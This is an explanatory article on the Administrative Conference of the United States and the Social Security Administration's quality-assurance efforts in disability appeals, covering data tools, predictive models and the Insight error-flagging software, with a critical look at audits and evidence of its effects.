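# The Administrative Conference of the United States on quality assurance and AI tools in agency adjudication

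## Disability appeals and the first data tools, 1973 to 2015

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that studies how efficient, adequate and fair other agencies' procedures are and sends recommendations to those agencies, the President, Congress and the Judicial Conference (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2016). It operated from 1968 until it lost its funding in 1995, and reopened in 2010.

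One of ACUS's oldest subjects is agency adjudication, in which a government agency, rather than a court, decides individual cases such as benefit claims. In 1973 ACUS urged agencies that decide benefit claims to set up quality assurance systems, which review an agency's own decisions to find and correct both single errors and recurring problems. It repeated the call in December 2021. By then the Social Security Administration (SSA) had software called Insight that flags possible errors in disability decisions for staff. The groundwork for Insight consisted largely of electronic forms, error counts and training courses in the office that handles SSA's last internal appeals.

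### How a disability claim moves through SSA

SSA pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022). Gerald Ray, a former SSA appeals judge and executive, co-wrote the chapter and led much of the work it describes.

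A claim can pass through four levels inside the agency. A state Disability Determination Service makes the initial decision, and a claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration. The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA official who decides the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The fourth is review of the judge's decision by the Appeals Council, which, with its staff, makes up the Office of Appellate Operations. The Council can refuse review, dismiss the appeal, decide the case itself or remand it to the judge for more work. After that the claimant can sue in federal district court.

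At the hearing level alone, 625 judges disposed of 180,000 cases in fiscal 1976, or 288 each. Lubbers told Congress that SSA expected 832,000 cases in 2012 and had about 1,400 judges, or nearly 600 cases per judge.

Adult claims go through a five-step test, which SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) gives in an appendix:

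1. If the claimant is still doing "substantial gainful activity", SSA denies the claim. In 2018 the threshold was average earnings above $1,180 a month for a claimant who was not blind.
2. If the claimant has no medically determinable impairment, or none severe enough to limit basic work activities significantly, SSA denies the claim.
3. If the impairment meets or medically equals an entry in SSA's Listing of Impairments, SSA finds the claimant disabled.
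4. Otherwise SSA assesses the claimant's residual functional capacity, the most that the person can still do despite the impairment. If that is enough for the claimant's past work, SSA denies the claim.
5. If it is not, SSA asks whether the claimant could do any other work, given the same capacity and the claimant's age, education and experience. A claimant who could not is disabled.

Much of the difficulty lies in assessing residual functional capacity. The rules measure physical limits in units, such as ten-pound steps for lifting, but grade mental limits with poorly defined words like "moderate" and "marked." In *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program*, Ray and Sklar (2019), both former SSA executives, counted billions of possible combinations of these limits, which an adjudicator must compare with the demands of actual jobs.

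### What appeals miss

In the 1970s a team led by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw found that judges applying this test reached widely different results, apparently because of subjective factors. Mashaw later observed in *How Much of What Quality?* that federal courts were reversing or remanding nearly half of the denials that reached them, and that a neutral observer might think the system "wildly out of control". SSA's own quality reviewers noted only relatively clear errors, and did so after payment had begun, when nobody could correct a mistaken award.

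When an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals leave many of them undetected, as Ho, Marcus and Ray (2022) argued in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, an essay on their work for ACUS. Figures in *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers 2015) support this. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, claimants took 37 to 45 percent of appealable hearing decisions to the Appeals Council, so most never reached it. Mistaken awards rarely did, because claimants who win have little reason to appeal. A remand also corrects only one case. Council members had noticed over the years that the most common reasons for remand stayed much the same, which suggests that judges and their decision writers were learning little from remands.

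Mashaw treated accuracy as a management problem, while the law of the time tended to rely on court-like procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments, on the premise that such procedure would make decisions more accurate. Mashaw argued that few claims reach a court, so most of the due process that claimants receive depends on what happens inside the agency, and the agency therefore has to examine its own work.

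In *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) built on Mashaw's research. It noted that claimants often lack the money or help to prepare a claim properly and to appeal a denial. It proposed that agencies rely on "positive caseload management" rather than appeals. In this cycle, an agency sets standards and methods for measuring accuracy, timeliness and fairness, applies them continuously to its decisions, and uses the results to find where performance needs to improve. ACUS wanted statistics detailed enough to separate types of case and issue, to distinguish a badly reasoned decision from a badly developed file, and, where appropriate, to identify the individual adjudicator.

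That last item proved contentious. In 1980 Congress ordered SSA to review more hearing decisions on its own initiative, and SSA began with the judges who granted the most claims. An association of judges sued, arguing that the reviews intruded on their independence. SSA stopped targeting those judges, and its regulations now bar the Appeals Council from using a judge's name or hearing office to choose cases for correction.

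ACUS returned to the subject in 1978, when it told SSA to look for the causes of errors and prevent the errors from recurring. In 1987 it proposed that the Appeals Council take far fewer individual appeals and spend its time studying the system and guiding judges. It added that Congress and SSA should seriously consider abolishing the Council if reforming it brought no improvement.

SSA did not take up the advice on quality assurance at the time. For two years from 1995, it lent some of the Council's analysts to the hearing offices, and the Council's own backlog grew. In an audit of the recovery plan that followed, SSA's Office of the Inspector General found that the Council's pending cases had grown from 22,000 in 1994 to 145,000 in 1999. The average wait rose from 118 days to 458.

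### Turning decisions into data

Before 2008, the analysts who prepared cases for the Council mostly wrote free-form notes that described possible grounds for remand and recommended a course of action. Errors recorded this way were hard to count. Electronic case files, which SSA introduced in the early 2000s, made a better method possible. The form it took came partly by accident from a reform that SSA tested in the Boston region from 2006. The reform was meant to replace the Council with a new board, which would have used natural language processing (computer methods that extract information from ordinary text) to pick out error-prone cases. A new commissioner, Michael Astrue, cut the reform back, and SSA's programmers reworked the electronic forms they had designed for the board.

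The result was the Appeals Council Analysis Tool (ACAT), which went live in March 2008 as part of the Council's new system for holding case files and recording what staff did in each case. ACAT was built on a decision tree. Ray and other Council members had broken the five-step test into smaller questions and traced the proper route to each of about 2,000 types of decision. By 2015 the tool contained more than 500 questions, but analysts answered only those that the case called for. If a judge found a severe impairment at step two and went straight to past work without deciding what the claimant could still do, the form recorded where the judge had departed from the proper route.

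With a tree of this kind, it is easier to spot a skipped question than a poor answer. Rating a claimant's depression "moderate" or "marked" is still a matter of judgment, and the Council said it did not intend the tree to direct judges' conclusions.

The Council also narrowed its definition of quality. Reviewers elsewhere in SSA had often asked only whether the outcome was acceptable. According to Glaze and colleagues, the Council required a decision to get the facts right, follow adequate procedure, rest on the evidence in the file and comply with agency policy. Even a deserved award would fail that test if it was reached improperly. Ray and Sklar distrusted the older national reviews because they had reported high accuracy year after year, which would mean that changes in leadership, policy, training and technology had made almost no difference.

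The Office of Appellate Operations needed staff as well as forms to do its analysis. SSA's personnel staff would not let it hire data scientists, saying that the office's job was to process cases. The office was allowed to hire lawyers, so it looked for lawyers with degrees in data science and borrowed specialists from other parts of SSA.

One of their products was the heat map, a table that uses color to highlight its largest numbers. In the sample that Glaze and colleagues reproduce, each row is a reason for remand, each column is a federal district court, and each cell shows the percentage of that court's remands that cited that reason. A single dark cell points to something local, while a row that is dark throughout suggests a problem with the policy itself. The Council used heat maps to find rules that adjudicators interpreted differently. Staff then proposed clarifications and made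 hundreds of changes to the procedural manual for hearings and appeals.

The Council used focused reviews to examine the work of individual judges. In October 2010 it set up a Division of Quality with about 60 analysts. The division drew random samples of unappealed decisions, between about 3,700 and 7,100 a year up to 2014, and from 2011 it also examined outliers. Some judges were granting nearly every claim and about a dozen were granting fewer than one in ten, although SSA was supposed to assign cases at random. Reviewers would take 60 or more decisions that shared an anomaly, study a smaller set in depth, agree on their findings and report to senior managers, who arranged feedback for the judge. To respect the ban on targeting, they reviewed only cases that were already closed to correction. The reviews could therefore improve a judge's later decisions, but they did not help claimants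 whom the judge had already wrongly refused.

The reviewers concluded that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges under pressure from heavy caseloads had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result, so the remedy was mostly training. The Council wrote modules tied to particular reasons for remand, with a short desk guide first and the full regulations below it. It also began linking the modules to a web page where judges could see data about their own work.

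The title of Ray and Lubbers' article credits ACUS with "a Push", but both men had a stake in the story. Ray was a leader of the work, and Jeffrey Lubbers was a former research director of ACUS. The dates support a modest version of that claim. ACUS had asked for this kind of analysis decades earlier, but ACAT, the Division of Quality and the focused reviews all came before its next major recommendation on the subject, in 2013. That recommendation came out of a study of inconsistency among judges that SSA had requested. ACUS advised the Council to select unappealed decisions for review by neutral, announced criteria, including statistical predictions of error, without targeting judges or using the results to discipline them. ACUS's influence is easiest to see in the selective sampling that the Division of Quality began in the summer of 2014.

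### Did the tools raise output?

The Office of Appellate Operations became much more productive in these years. The table combines figures from Ray and Sklar with 2011 figures from Ray and Lubbers.

| Fiscal year | Staff | Appeals completed | Per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 945 | 89,066 | 94 |
| 2011 | 1,269 | 126,992 | 100 |
| 2013 | 1,210 | 176,251 | 146 |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 160,776 | 161 |

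Ray and Lubbers attribute the gains up to 2013 to data analysis. In a later chapter that Ray helped write, Glaze and colleagues instead credit numeric performance standards for staff, productivity goals for each branch, a reorganized flow of cases and better training. On this account, the extra output came first and freed people for the data work.

The second version fits the other evidence better. The office had introduced numeric standards in 2006. When SSA suspended such standards in 1990, analysts' output fell from 1.8 cases a day to 1.4, and it rose to 2.0 after SSA restored them in 1992. These figures rest on one author's memory of old monthly reports. New training cut the time recruits needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Sorting cases had also raised output without elaborate analysis. In 2000 the Council separated simple appeals from complex ones and gave the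 simple ones to volunteers who could keep up a fast pace. The Council completed about 43,000 cases in the half-year before the change and more than 82,000 in the half-year after.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the tools with the gain. Output per staff member had barely changed three years after ACAT was introduced, then rose by almost half in two years. Staff numbers had grown by a third between 2009 and 2011, so part of the rise may have come from newer staff learning the job.

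The mix of work changed as well. The share of cases in which the Council granted review fell from 25 percent in 2010 to 16 percent in 2014, which made the average case quicker, because one Council member can refuse review but granting it takes two or three. The fall could mean that judges were sending up better decisions, or that a Council under pressure to produce was letting more pass. The Council also trained the judges whose decisions it reviewed, and the same uncertainty applies to the "agreement rate", the share of a judge's reviewed decisions that the Council left standing, which rose from the mid-70s in 2012 to nearly 90 percent in 2015.

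Outside checks gave mixed results. Ray and Lubbers cite an Inspector General's audit of judges with unusually high output and award rates, in which the share of cases with quality issues fell from 66 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2013. Court remands as a percentage of new court cases fell from 50 to 37 over the same years, then rose to 47 in 2014.

The Appeals Council completed about twice as many appeals in 2013 as in 2007, yet pending cases tripled from about 53,000 to about 157,000 and the average wait grew from 227 days to 364. These figures come from *Request for Review Workloads at the Appeals Council* (2014), by the Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General, as quoted in the blog post *The Appeals Council Is A Mess* (2014). The backlog was still about 160,000 in March 2014, according to the SSA's *Appeals Council Requests for Review*. The Council had nearly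 eliminated its oldest cases, but appeals were arriving faster than its staff could decide them.

### Two experiments with the queue

The office also tried changing the order in which employees worked on cases, because an analyst who has just looked up the rules on one kind of impairment should handle the next such case faster. SSA read the law as forbidding units that specialize in particular types of case, so employees kept the same kinds of work and only the order changed. Using data from ACAT and the hearing offices, data scientists sorted pending appeals into small batches with a clustering analysis, which groups items by their similarity across many characteristics.

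Ray and Sklar report that batching cut processing time by nearly 12 percent and improved work quality by 7.5 percent. They do not say how they measured quality or what they compared the batches with. Glaze and colleagues say only that the project, which ran for a limited time, "appeared" to save time and rework. Batching is plausible and takes few resources, but the percentages are hard to rely on.

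In the other experiment, SSA tried to predict which claimants waiting for a hearing would win. It already had predictive models meant to help senior attorneys find claims they could grant without a hearing. Those attorneys granted 54,186 claims in 2010. When the Appeals Council looked into the program, it found many errors and many offices that were not using the models at all. Council staff and SSA economists then built a new model using a method called naive Bayes.

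Naive Bayes starts from the overall frequency of an outcome and adjusts it for each known characteristic of a case:

P(award | characteristics) ∝ P(award) × P(characteristic 1 | award) × P(characteristic 2 | award) × …

The program makes the same calculation for the opposite outcome and scales the two results so that they add to one. If claimants over 55 were twice as common among past awards as among past denials, being over 55 would double the odds of an award, whatever else is in the file. The method is called "naive" because it treats the characteristics as independent once the outcome is known. In practice, characteristics overlap. Age is associated with certain illnesses, for example, so the model can count the same evidence twice and produce probabilities too close to zero or one.

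This model certainly marked too many cases as likely awards. It marked 10 percent, while the average rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent. Glaze and colleagues do not say which cases that rate covers, but it cannot be the ordinary award rate at hearings, which was 58 percent in 1980. If both percentages are based on the same cases, at least seven in ten of the marked claims were false positives.

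The inflated probabilities mattered less than they might seem to, because SSA managers used the scores to move likely awards to the front of the line. Adjudicators then decided those cases in the usual way, without seeing the scores. When the model wrongly flagged a case, other claimants waited a little longer. The ranking could still be useful if true awards tended to score higher than other cases, and SSA officials said the model did help bring likely awards forward.

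A related model searched for claims that SSA had dismissed on procedural grounds but would otherwise probably have granted. According to Ray and Sklar, most of these claimants were too impaired to meet the demands of the hearing process.

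## The Insight software and what its tests showed, 2015 to 2019

In 2015 Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed that the Office of Appellate Operations build software to read disability decisions and point out possible errors. The office's analysts already used an electronic form, the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, to record the errors they found. Glaze's proposal led to Insight, a program to help them find errors.

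Managers let Glaze set aside some regular legal work to develop Insight. In their chapter on SSA, Glaze and colleagues call the first version an "under the desk" proof of concept and describe the office's general approach as "stealth innovation." SSA had turned down the office's early requests for staff, so the office stopped advertising its data projects or asking for money for them. It eventually assigned about six percent of its own employees to such exploratory work. Some of this work was slow and required good lawyers to label past decisions by hand to train the software.

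After the prototype won support, SSA paid for professional developers and a version that thousands of employees could use. According to a 2018 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, published in April 2019, SSA had by then spent more than $3.4 million on Insight and had not estimated its maintenance costs.

### From decision text to quality flag

Insight runs as a web application, and a user starts an analysis with a click. It then works in four steps:

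1. Insight uses natural language processing to extract findings and reasons from the text of the decision, such as whether the judge considered an impairment severe.
2. It retrieves data about the case and the claimant from SSA's case management systems, including the claimant's history of claims.
3. It applies fixed rules and machine learning models to the combined information to look for contradictions and departures from policy.
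4. It displays quality flags with links to the relevant policies, and the user decides whether each flag points to a real problem and what to do about it.

Fixed rules suit problems that a programmer can define exactly. A probabilistic model learns from decisions that lawyers have labeled and estimates how likely a new decision is to have the same problem. By 2020, Insight could check for roughly 30 quality issues. Many of its flags used fairly simple machine learning, without the deep learning methods that had by then transformed language processing.

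One of Insight's checks compares the claimant's age with the rule cited in the decision. At the last step of the disability test, SSA uses tables, known as the grid rules, that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for particular combinations of residual functional capacity, age, education and work experience. Suppose a decision dated March 3, 2018 cites a rule for people aged 55 or over. Insight extracts the citation from the text and takes the claimant's date of birth from the case management system. If the claimant was born on June 10, 1965, they were 52 on the date of the decision and the rule cannot apply, so the software can flag the error. The text alone might not reveal the mistake, because a writer who had the wrong age in mind could have written an internally consistent decision.

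A claimant born three years earlier would be a harder case. If the disability allegedly began on February 1, 2016, this person was 53 at the start of the period and 55 at the end, so the rule might fit only part of it. Insight calculates the claimant's age at both ends of the period, but a person still has to work out how the change in age affects the claim. SSA designed the software not to decide any part of a case or recommend a particular correction, and its interface includes a reminder that a flag is only a starting point for the user's own analysis.

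The rigid form of SSA decisions made the first step, extraction, much easier. Staff write decisions from templates that follow the disability test in order, with a prompt for each step's finding. A sentence about back pain could be a summary of testimony, a finding that the impairment is severe, or part of the assessment of what the claimant can still do. Its position in the template helps show which it is.

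Insight works from the decision and structured case data and does not weigh the medical evidence, which limits what it can check. A decision that misreports a doctor's findings would fail the Appeals Council's definition of quality, but it could pass Insight's checks if it is internally consistent and cites the right rules. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge the general point, writing that tools like Insight would need the same information as human staff to match their accuracy and breadth.

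Insight also does some clerical work. It calculates the deadline for an appeal, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, works out the claimant's body mass index from reported height and weight, and fills in the basic facts of the case on an analyst's form. According to the Social Security Administration's data catalog, it also produces structured data on the content and quality of decisions, which SSA previously lacked. An agency can use such data to look for recurring problems, as the Appeals Council had done with its analysts' forms.

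### Before a decision and after it

SSA uses Insight at two stages. In the hearing offices, a judge traditionally gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision for the judge's review. The writer can run Insight on the draft and correct problems before SSA issues the decision. On appeal, an analyst runs Insight on a decision the claimant has already received, then recommends what the Appeals Council should do. An error in a draft may take only a few minutes to fix, but one found on appeal may mean a remand and months more waiting.

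A drawback of early use is that a writer can remove a flag for conflicting statements by changing one of them without checking the evidence to find out which was right. The decision would then have fewer flags, and might look better to a reviewer, without being more accurate. Comparing the number of flags before and after editing would therefore be a poor measure of quality on its own.

### The comparison in the appeals office

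The Office of Appellate Operations began a voluntary pilot of Insight in January 2017, in three branches that handled disability appeals and one that reviewed quality. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that 46 analysts, or 83 percent of those with access, used the software on 660 decisions, an average of about 14 each. Nearly all said they understood its flags, most found the flags accurate and useful, and more than 70 percent said they would use the software again.

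Some people at SSA had worried that Insight would slow the work down. The office found no sign of that, and in August 2017 it opened the software to all its analysts and adjudicators. Using it was still voluntary.

The office then examined about 50,000 appeals and quality reviews from the first five months of general access. Analysts used Insight 55 to 60 percent of the time. Users recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users. Adjudicators returned 12.6 percent of users' cases for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5 percent of non-users' cases. Average processing time was also 4.7 days shorter for users.

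Insight may have produced these results, but they could also have arisen because careful analysts were more willing to try it. Such analysts would find more errors and have less work sent back with or without the software. Analysts could also choose which cases to use Insight on, so the cases handled with and without it may have differed. As late as November 2018, SSA was not using Insight on dismissals or partially favorable decisions. If the office counted these among the cases handled without Insight, part of the gap could come from the type of case. Nothing in the audit indicates that the office adjusted for differences in analysts or cases.

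Returns could also have fallen because adjudicators, who used Insight about 25 percent of the time, had sometimes seen the same flags as the analysts. An analyst and an adjudicator who have seen the same flags are more likely to agree about a case, even if both have overlooked the same error. A lower return rate saves work, but it is only a partial measure of accuracy.

The office calculated the 4.7-day saving after filtering out the extra time caused by referrals to medical staff, critical cases and actions that need two judges, such as remands. If Insight helped analysts find more serious errors, more cases should have gone to two judges and taken longer, but the adjusted figure leaves out that extra time. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring how quickly people handle otherwise similar cases, but the result does not show that the office as a whole became 4.7 days faster.

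The office could have learned more by giving randomly chosen analysts access first, or by comparing the same people's work before and after they started using Insight. The gap in returned cases is large, so it is plausible that Insight had some benefit, but the size of that benefit is unknown.

### Precision and missed errors

A second study in the same office looked closely at two quality flags and put their precision above 86 percent. Precision answers only one of two questions about a flag:

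precision = correct flags ÷ all flags raised

recall = correct flags ÷ all real errors

Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions contain a certain error, and Insight flags 100 decisions, 86 of them correctly. Its precision is 86 percent, so analysts waste little time on false alarms, but its recall is only 43 percent because it missed 114 of the 200 errors. To measure recall, reviewers would have to look for the same error in a sample of decisions that Insight had not flagged. The audit reports no recall figure for Insight.

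Missed errors matter more if people begin to treat an absence of flags as reassurance. One user told the auditors that Insight had found no legal errors in a hearing decision where the user had found several. Another complained that Insight had wrongly flagged the claimant's residual functional capacity in a decision that followed the appeals office's own advice. These anecdotes show that both kinds of mistake occurred, but they cannot establish an error rate.

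The study covered only two of Insight's flags, so it is also unclear how far the result applies to the rest of the software. A flag that checks a date against a rule could be far more reliable than one that judges the quality of an explanation. Experts in the appeals office had assembled the policy links behind the flags, and other teams in the same office had checked them. SSA's Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent across the agency, had not reviewed the flags. Insight could therefore have applied the appeals office's reading of a rule precisely even where the policy office would have read it differently.

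### The hearing offices

SSA became interested in using Insight at the hearing level because of its backlog. Between the end of fiscal 2010 and the end of fiscal 2016, pending hearings rose from about 705,000 to 1.12 million, and average processing time rose from 426 days to 543. In a 2017 update to its plan for reducing the backlog, SSA said it would extend Insight to hearing offices and predicted better drafts and fewer remands.

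The Office of Hearings Operations, which runs those offices, started using Insight at five sites on September 26, 2017 and extended it to all decision writers a year later. It required writers to use the software for fully favorable decisions, while the appeals office continued to leave the choice to its staff. SSA planned to extend the requirement to unfavorable decisions if a policy review and further analysis supported it.

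For the rollout, SSA counted how often employees used Insight and which flags it raised. Employees used it 6,636 times between April and August 2018, counting repeated runs on the same decision separately. SSA did not compare the quality of decisions written with and without Insight, or track how many of those decisions the Appeals Council sent back, so the SSA Office of the Inspector General could not determine whether Insight had improved the drafts or reduced remands. When the auditors shared their preliminary results in February 2019, SSA replied that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands because many factors affect them, but it had not changed the prediction in its plan.

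Because the test used fully favorable decisions, it was also unlikely to show a visible effect on remands. Winning claimants rarely appeal, and the Appeals Council itself checked only 1.6 percent of favorable hearing decisions before payment in fiscal 2014 and 2015. Insight might have prevented mistaken awards, or made good ones easier to defend, without changing the remand rate much. Unfavorable decisions, which lead to most appeals, would have been a better test.

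A gradual rollout can serve as an experiment. SSA could have compared the offices that received Insight early with similar offices still waiting for it, and checked whether their results were already diverging before the rollout. It would have had to wait for results, since an appeal can take many months to produce a remand, and it would have needed records linking each use of Insight to the later history of the case.

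### What users reported

The auditors also sent a survey to 633 employees with access to Insight. Of these, 302 (48 percent) replied, and 274 of those who replied had used the software on at least one case. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports the answers by office, and the offices differ most on speed.

| Answer | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) | All (274 users) |
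|---|---|---|---|
| Flags useful | 155 (76%) | 48 (69%) | 203 (74%) |
| Flags accurate | 163 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 219 (80%) |
| Work faster | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) | 82 (30%) |
| No change in speed | 66 (32%) | 32 (46%) | 98 (36%) |
| Work slower | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) | 31 (11%) |
| Other answer on speed | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) | 63 (23%) |

In the appeals office, five times as many users said Insight made them faster as said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, more than twice as many said it made them slower as said it made them faster. One user suggested that this was because most of the feedback came after the writer had finished the case, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. Appeals analysts, by contrast, are already looking for errors, so a flag can shorten their search.

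Slower drafting could save time overall if it prevented remands, but the Social Security Administration (SSA) did not have the data to check. In its AI inventory, SSA describes Insight's alerts as "real-time" and says that staff can fix problems before a case moves to another employee or to the claimant. Alerts during drafting would at least reduce the rewriting that the user complained about.

The survey's favorable majority calls for some caution because people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and the hearing-office figures come from only 70 users. Users' opinions about accuracy also mostly reflect false alarms, since users can easily overlook an error that nobody has flagged. In their comments, 71 users said the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 said the flags were not material to their review. A flag can be accurate but immaterial if it identifies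 a genuine contradiction that has no bearing on whether the claimant is disabled.

SSA told the auditors that accuracy was a priority and that it would explain the meaning and limits of each flag more clearly, which should "improve perceptions of accuracy." Clearer explanations would help users who had misunderstood a flag but would not correct flags that were wrong.

### The auditors' recommendations and later claims

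The auditors recommended that SSA develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals, decide whether analysts in the appeals office should have to use it, and have the policy office review the flags. Both offices lacked performance measures for Insight. The appeals office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months because employees had to update the reports by hand, and it planned to resume when it had the resources.

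SSA agreed with each recommendation. It promised to build the systems needed to provide more feedback on Insight's effectiveness, but its reply gave no dates. Its existing plans for the hearing offices included counting how often users changed a decision after seeing a flag, surveying users, and comparing decisions written with and without Insight. The auditors noted that SSA would also need to track remands to test the prediction in its plan.

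The recommendations do not appear in the Social Security Administration's *Status of Open Government Accountability Office and Office of the Inspector General Recommendations*, a list of audit recommendations that were more than a year old and still open in March 2021. They had probably been closed by then, but the list has no information on what SSA did about them. Closing a recommendation to develop measures also would not show the results of those measures.

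In a 2022 chapter, Glaze and colleagues wrote that Insight's release "has proven" that AI working with human staff can produce "significant improvements in performance over humans alone." They cite internal SSA studies that associated Insight with better detection of errors on appeal and more correction of problems during drafting, but they give no figures for the drafting result. They also say that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remand rates "have been limited." This more cautious statement describes the evidence better, because most of it compares people who chose to use the software with people who did not. Two of the chapter's four authors also had a direct stake in the result. Glaze created Insight and managed its development at SSA, and Ray had led many of the projects that prepared the way for it.

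## The 2021 report and recommendation on quality assurance

ACUS returned to quality assurance in 2021. It asked Ray, Daniel Ho and David Marcus to report on how federal agencies check their own decisions and how they could do it better. Ho, a Stanford law professor, co-wrote the chapter on SSA with Ray, and Marcus is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The three finished their report in November. Two ACUS committees then proposed a recommendation, which ACUS adopted in December.

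Ray and his co-authors described this work in a 2022 essay in The Regulatory Review. They had analyzed data from an agency's case management system, surveyed the history of quality assurance in federal agencies, read thousands of pages of internal documents and interviewed officials at many agencies. Besides SSA, they had studied the immigration courts and the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals of initial benefits decisions. Their experience gave them unusual access, although Ray was partly assessing a system he had helped to build.

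The 2021 report concludes that no single model of quality assurance would suit every agency. Federal adjudication ranges from disability claims to patent examination, and agencies differ in their caseloads, budgets and relations with the courts that review them. The report therefore sets out six questions that each agency has to answer for itself.

### Six design questions

The first question is who should review decisions and how long reviewers should serve. A large agency with many cases might employ permanent reviewers to check a small but significant percentage of decisions. A small agency may not be able to afford this, but its adjudicators can still read and comment on each other's drafts, as adjudicators did at several agencies. Peer reviewers know the job and cost little. They may also be reluctant to criticize colleagues, and the agency will not see recurring problems unless someone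 collects their comments.

Permanent reviewers can apply one standard consistently, but they may lose touch with the pressures of deciding cases. The 2021 report favored reviewers with enough expertise to command respect and enough independence to say when a decision is wrong. It also suggested that adjudicators would take criticism better from people who understood their daily work. Rotating adjudicators through the review team would provide such reviewers, though those who will soon return to the hearing office may hesitate to fault future colleagues.

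An agency must also decide whether to review all adjudicators' work equally or concentrate on those with unusual results. Targeted review may uncover more problems, but it can look like an attempt to influence particular judges. The agency must separately decide how to select cases. For example, reviewers can examine a random sample of one judge's decisions or only decisions on a certain type of claim.

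The standard of review determines what counts as an error. Staff in SSA's hearing offices aim for decisions that are accurate and "legally sufficient", while the Appeals Council adopted a more detailed definition. The report also discusses whether reviewers should try to predict how a decision would fare in court. This standard would suit an agency that wants fewer remands. But courts mostly review denials, so an agency that relied on it alone could overlook mistaken awards.

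Reviewers who see a draft, such as decision writers using Insight, can stop an error before it reaches the claimant, but they delay the case and intervene in the judge's decision. Reviewing decisions after they are issued avoids both problems and shows what the agency sent out, but it happens too late to keep errors from reaching the claimant.

The last question is how to give feedback. SSA judges can use a web page called "How MI Doing?" to compare their speed, output and agreement rate with office, regional and national figures. Sometimes a reviewer and a judge disagree because the rule is unclear, and SSA has a program in which Appeals Council judges and hearing judges work out such differences together.

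### What a sample and an automated check would find

ACUS listed several ways to select cases for review. In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of being selected. In a stratified sample, the agency groups decisions, for example by office or type of claim, and samples from each group. An agency can also target cases with particular characteristics or review every decision.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 decisions a year, and 1,350 of them contain one error each, of one of three types. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 decisions, or 2 percent, and find every error in them. Software checks all 10,000 decisions, but only for citations of a rule meant for another age group, and it detects 70 percent of those errors.

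| Error | Decisions affected | Expected in the sample | Found by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the wrong age group | 500 | 10 | 350 |
| Medical report misread | 800 | 16 | 0 |
| New regulation misunderstood | 50 | 1 | 0 |

With the software, the agency could correct 350 decisions, compared with about 27 from the sample. But without the sample it would not know that misread medical reports are its most common error. The sample also gives an estimated overall error rate of 13.5 percent, plus or minus about five percentage points.

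Neither method is good at detecting the misunderstood regulation. The sample has a 36 percent chance of containing none of the 50 affected decisions, and a single example might look like an isolated slip. If all 50 came from one office that decides 250 cases a year, reviewers who sampled 50 of its decisions would expect to find about ten errors. If the agency already suspected a problem with the regulation, it could instead review every decision that cites the regulation. A targeted search would find more errors per hour of work but could not provide an agency-wide error rate.

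Ho, Marcus and Ray suggested that AI could let an agency with only enough staff to sample a few decisions evaluate all of them continuously. In the example, the software examines every decision but misses 1,000 of the 1,350 errors. Insight's reminder that a flag is only a starting point does not help with errors the software never flags, so an agency should also keep a random sample that includes unflagged decisions.

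### What ACUS recommended

According to the essay, ACUS advised agencies to consider quality assurance systems that promote accuracy, fairness, the perception of fairness, consistency between decisions, timeliness and efficiency. It advised agencies that already had such systems to check whether they were working. These goals can conflict, since a judge who spends longer on each file may make fewer mistakes but keep other claimants waiting.

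Much of the advice follows the six questions. ACUS recommended that agencies decide whether reviewers should rotate or stay permanently, considering both their expertise and their independence. It also recommended that agencies design their case management systems to collect useful data, then use the findings to improve decisions across the system while preserving adjudicators' independence.

ACUS also wanted agencies to disclose how their quality assurance systems work and to consider releasing case data with identifying details removed. Outside researchers could then test whether the systems achieve what the agencies claim.

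The recommendation is only advice, but Marcus has since argued for a stronger obligation for state courts. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) contends that the Constitution should require these courts to monitor and reduce their own errors in areas such as eviction and debt collection, where most defendants have no lawyer and so their formal right to contest a case is often of little use. The argument extends Mashaw's view of due process as partly a matter of management.

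### A test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Before writing the ACUS report, Ho and Marcus had studied a quality assurance program that failed. The Board of Veterans' Appeals set it up in 1998 to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts sent back. A team of experienced attorneys did an extra check of randomly chosen draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

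Because cases were selected for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average, so researchers could attribute later differences in their results to the review. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues used data on more than 500,000 cases and found that reviewed cases fared no better than the others. In a companion paper, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when the Board reviewed 5 to 10 percent of drafts. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise enough that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

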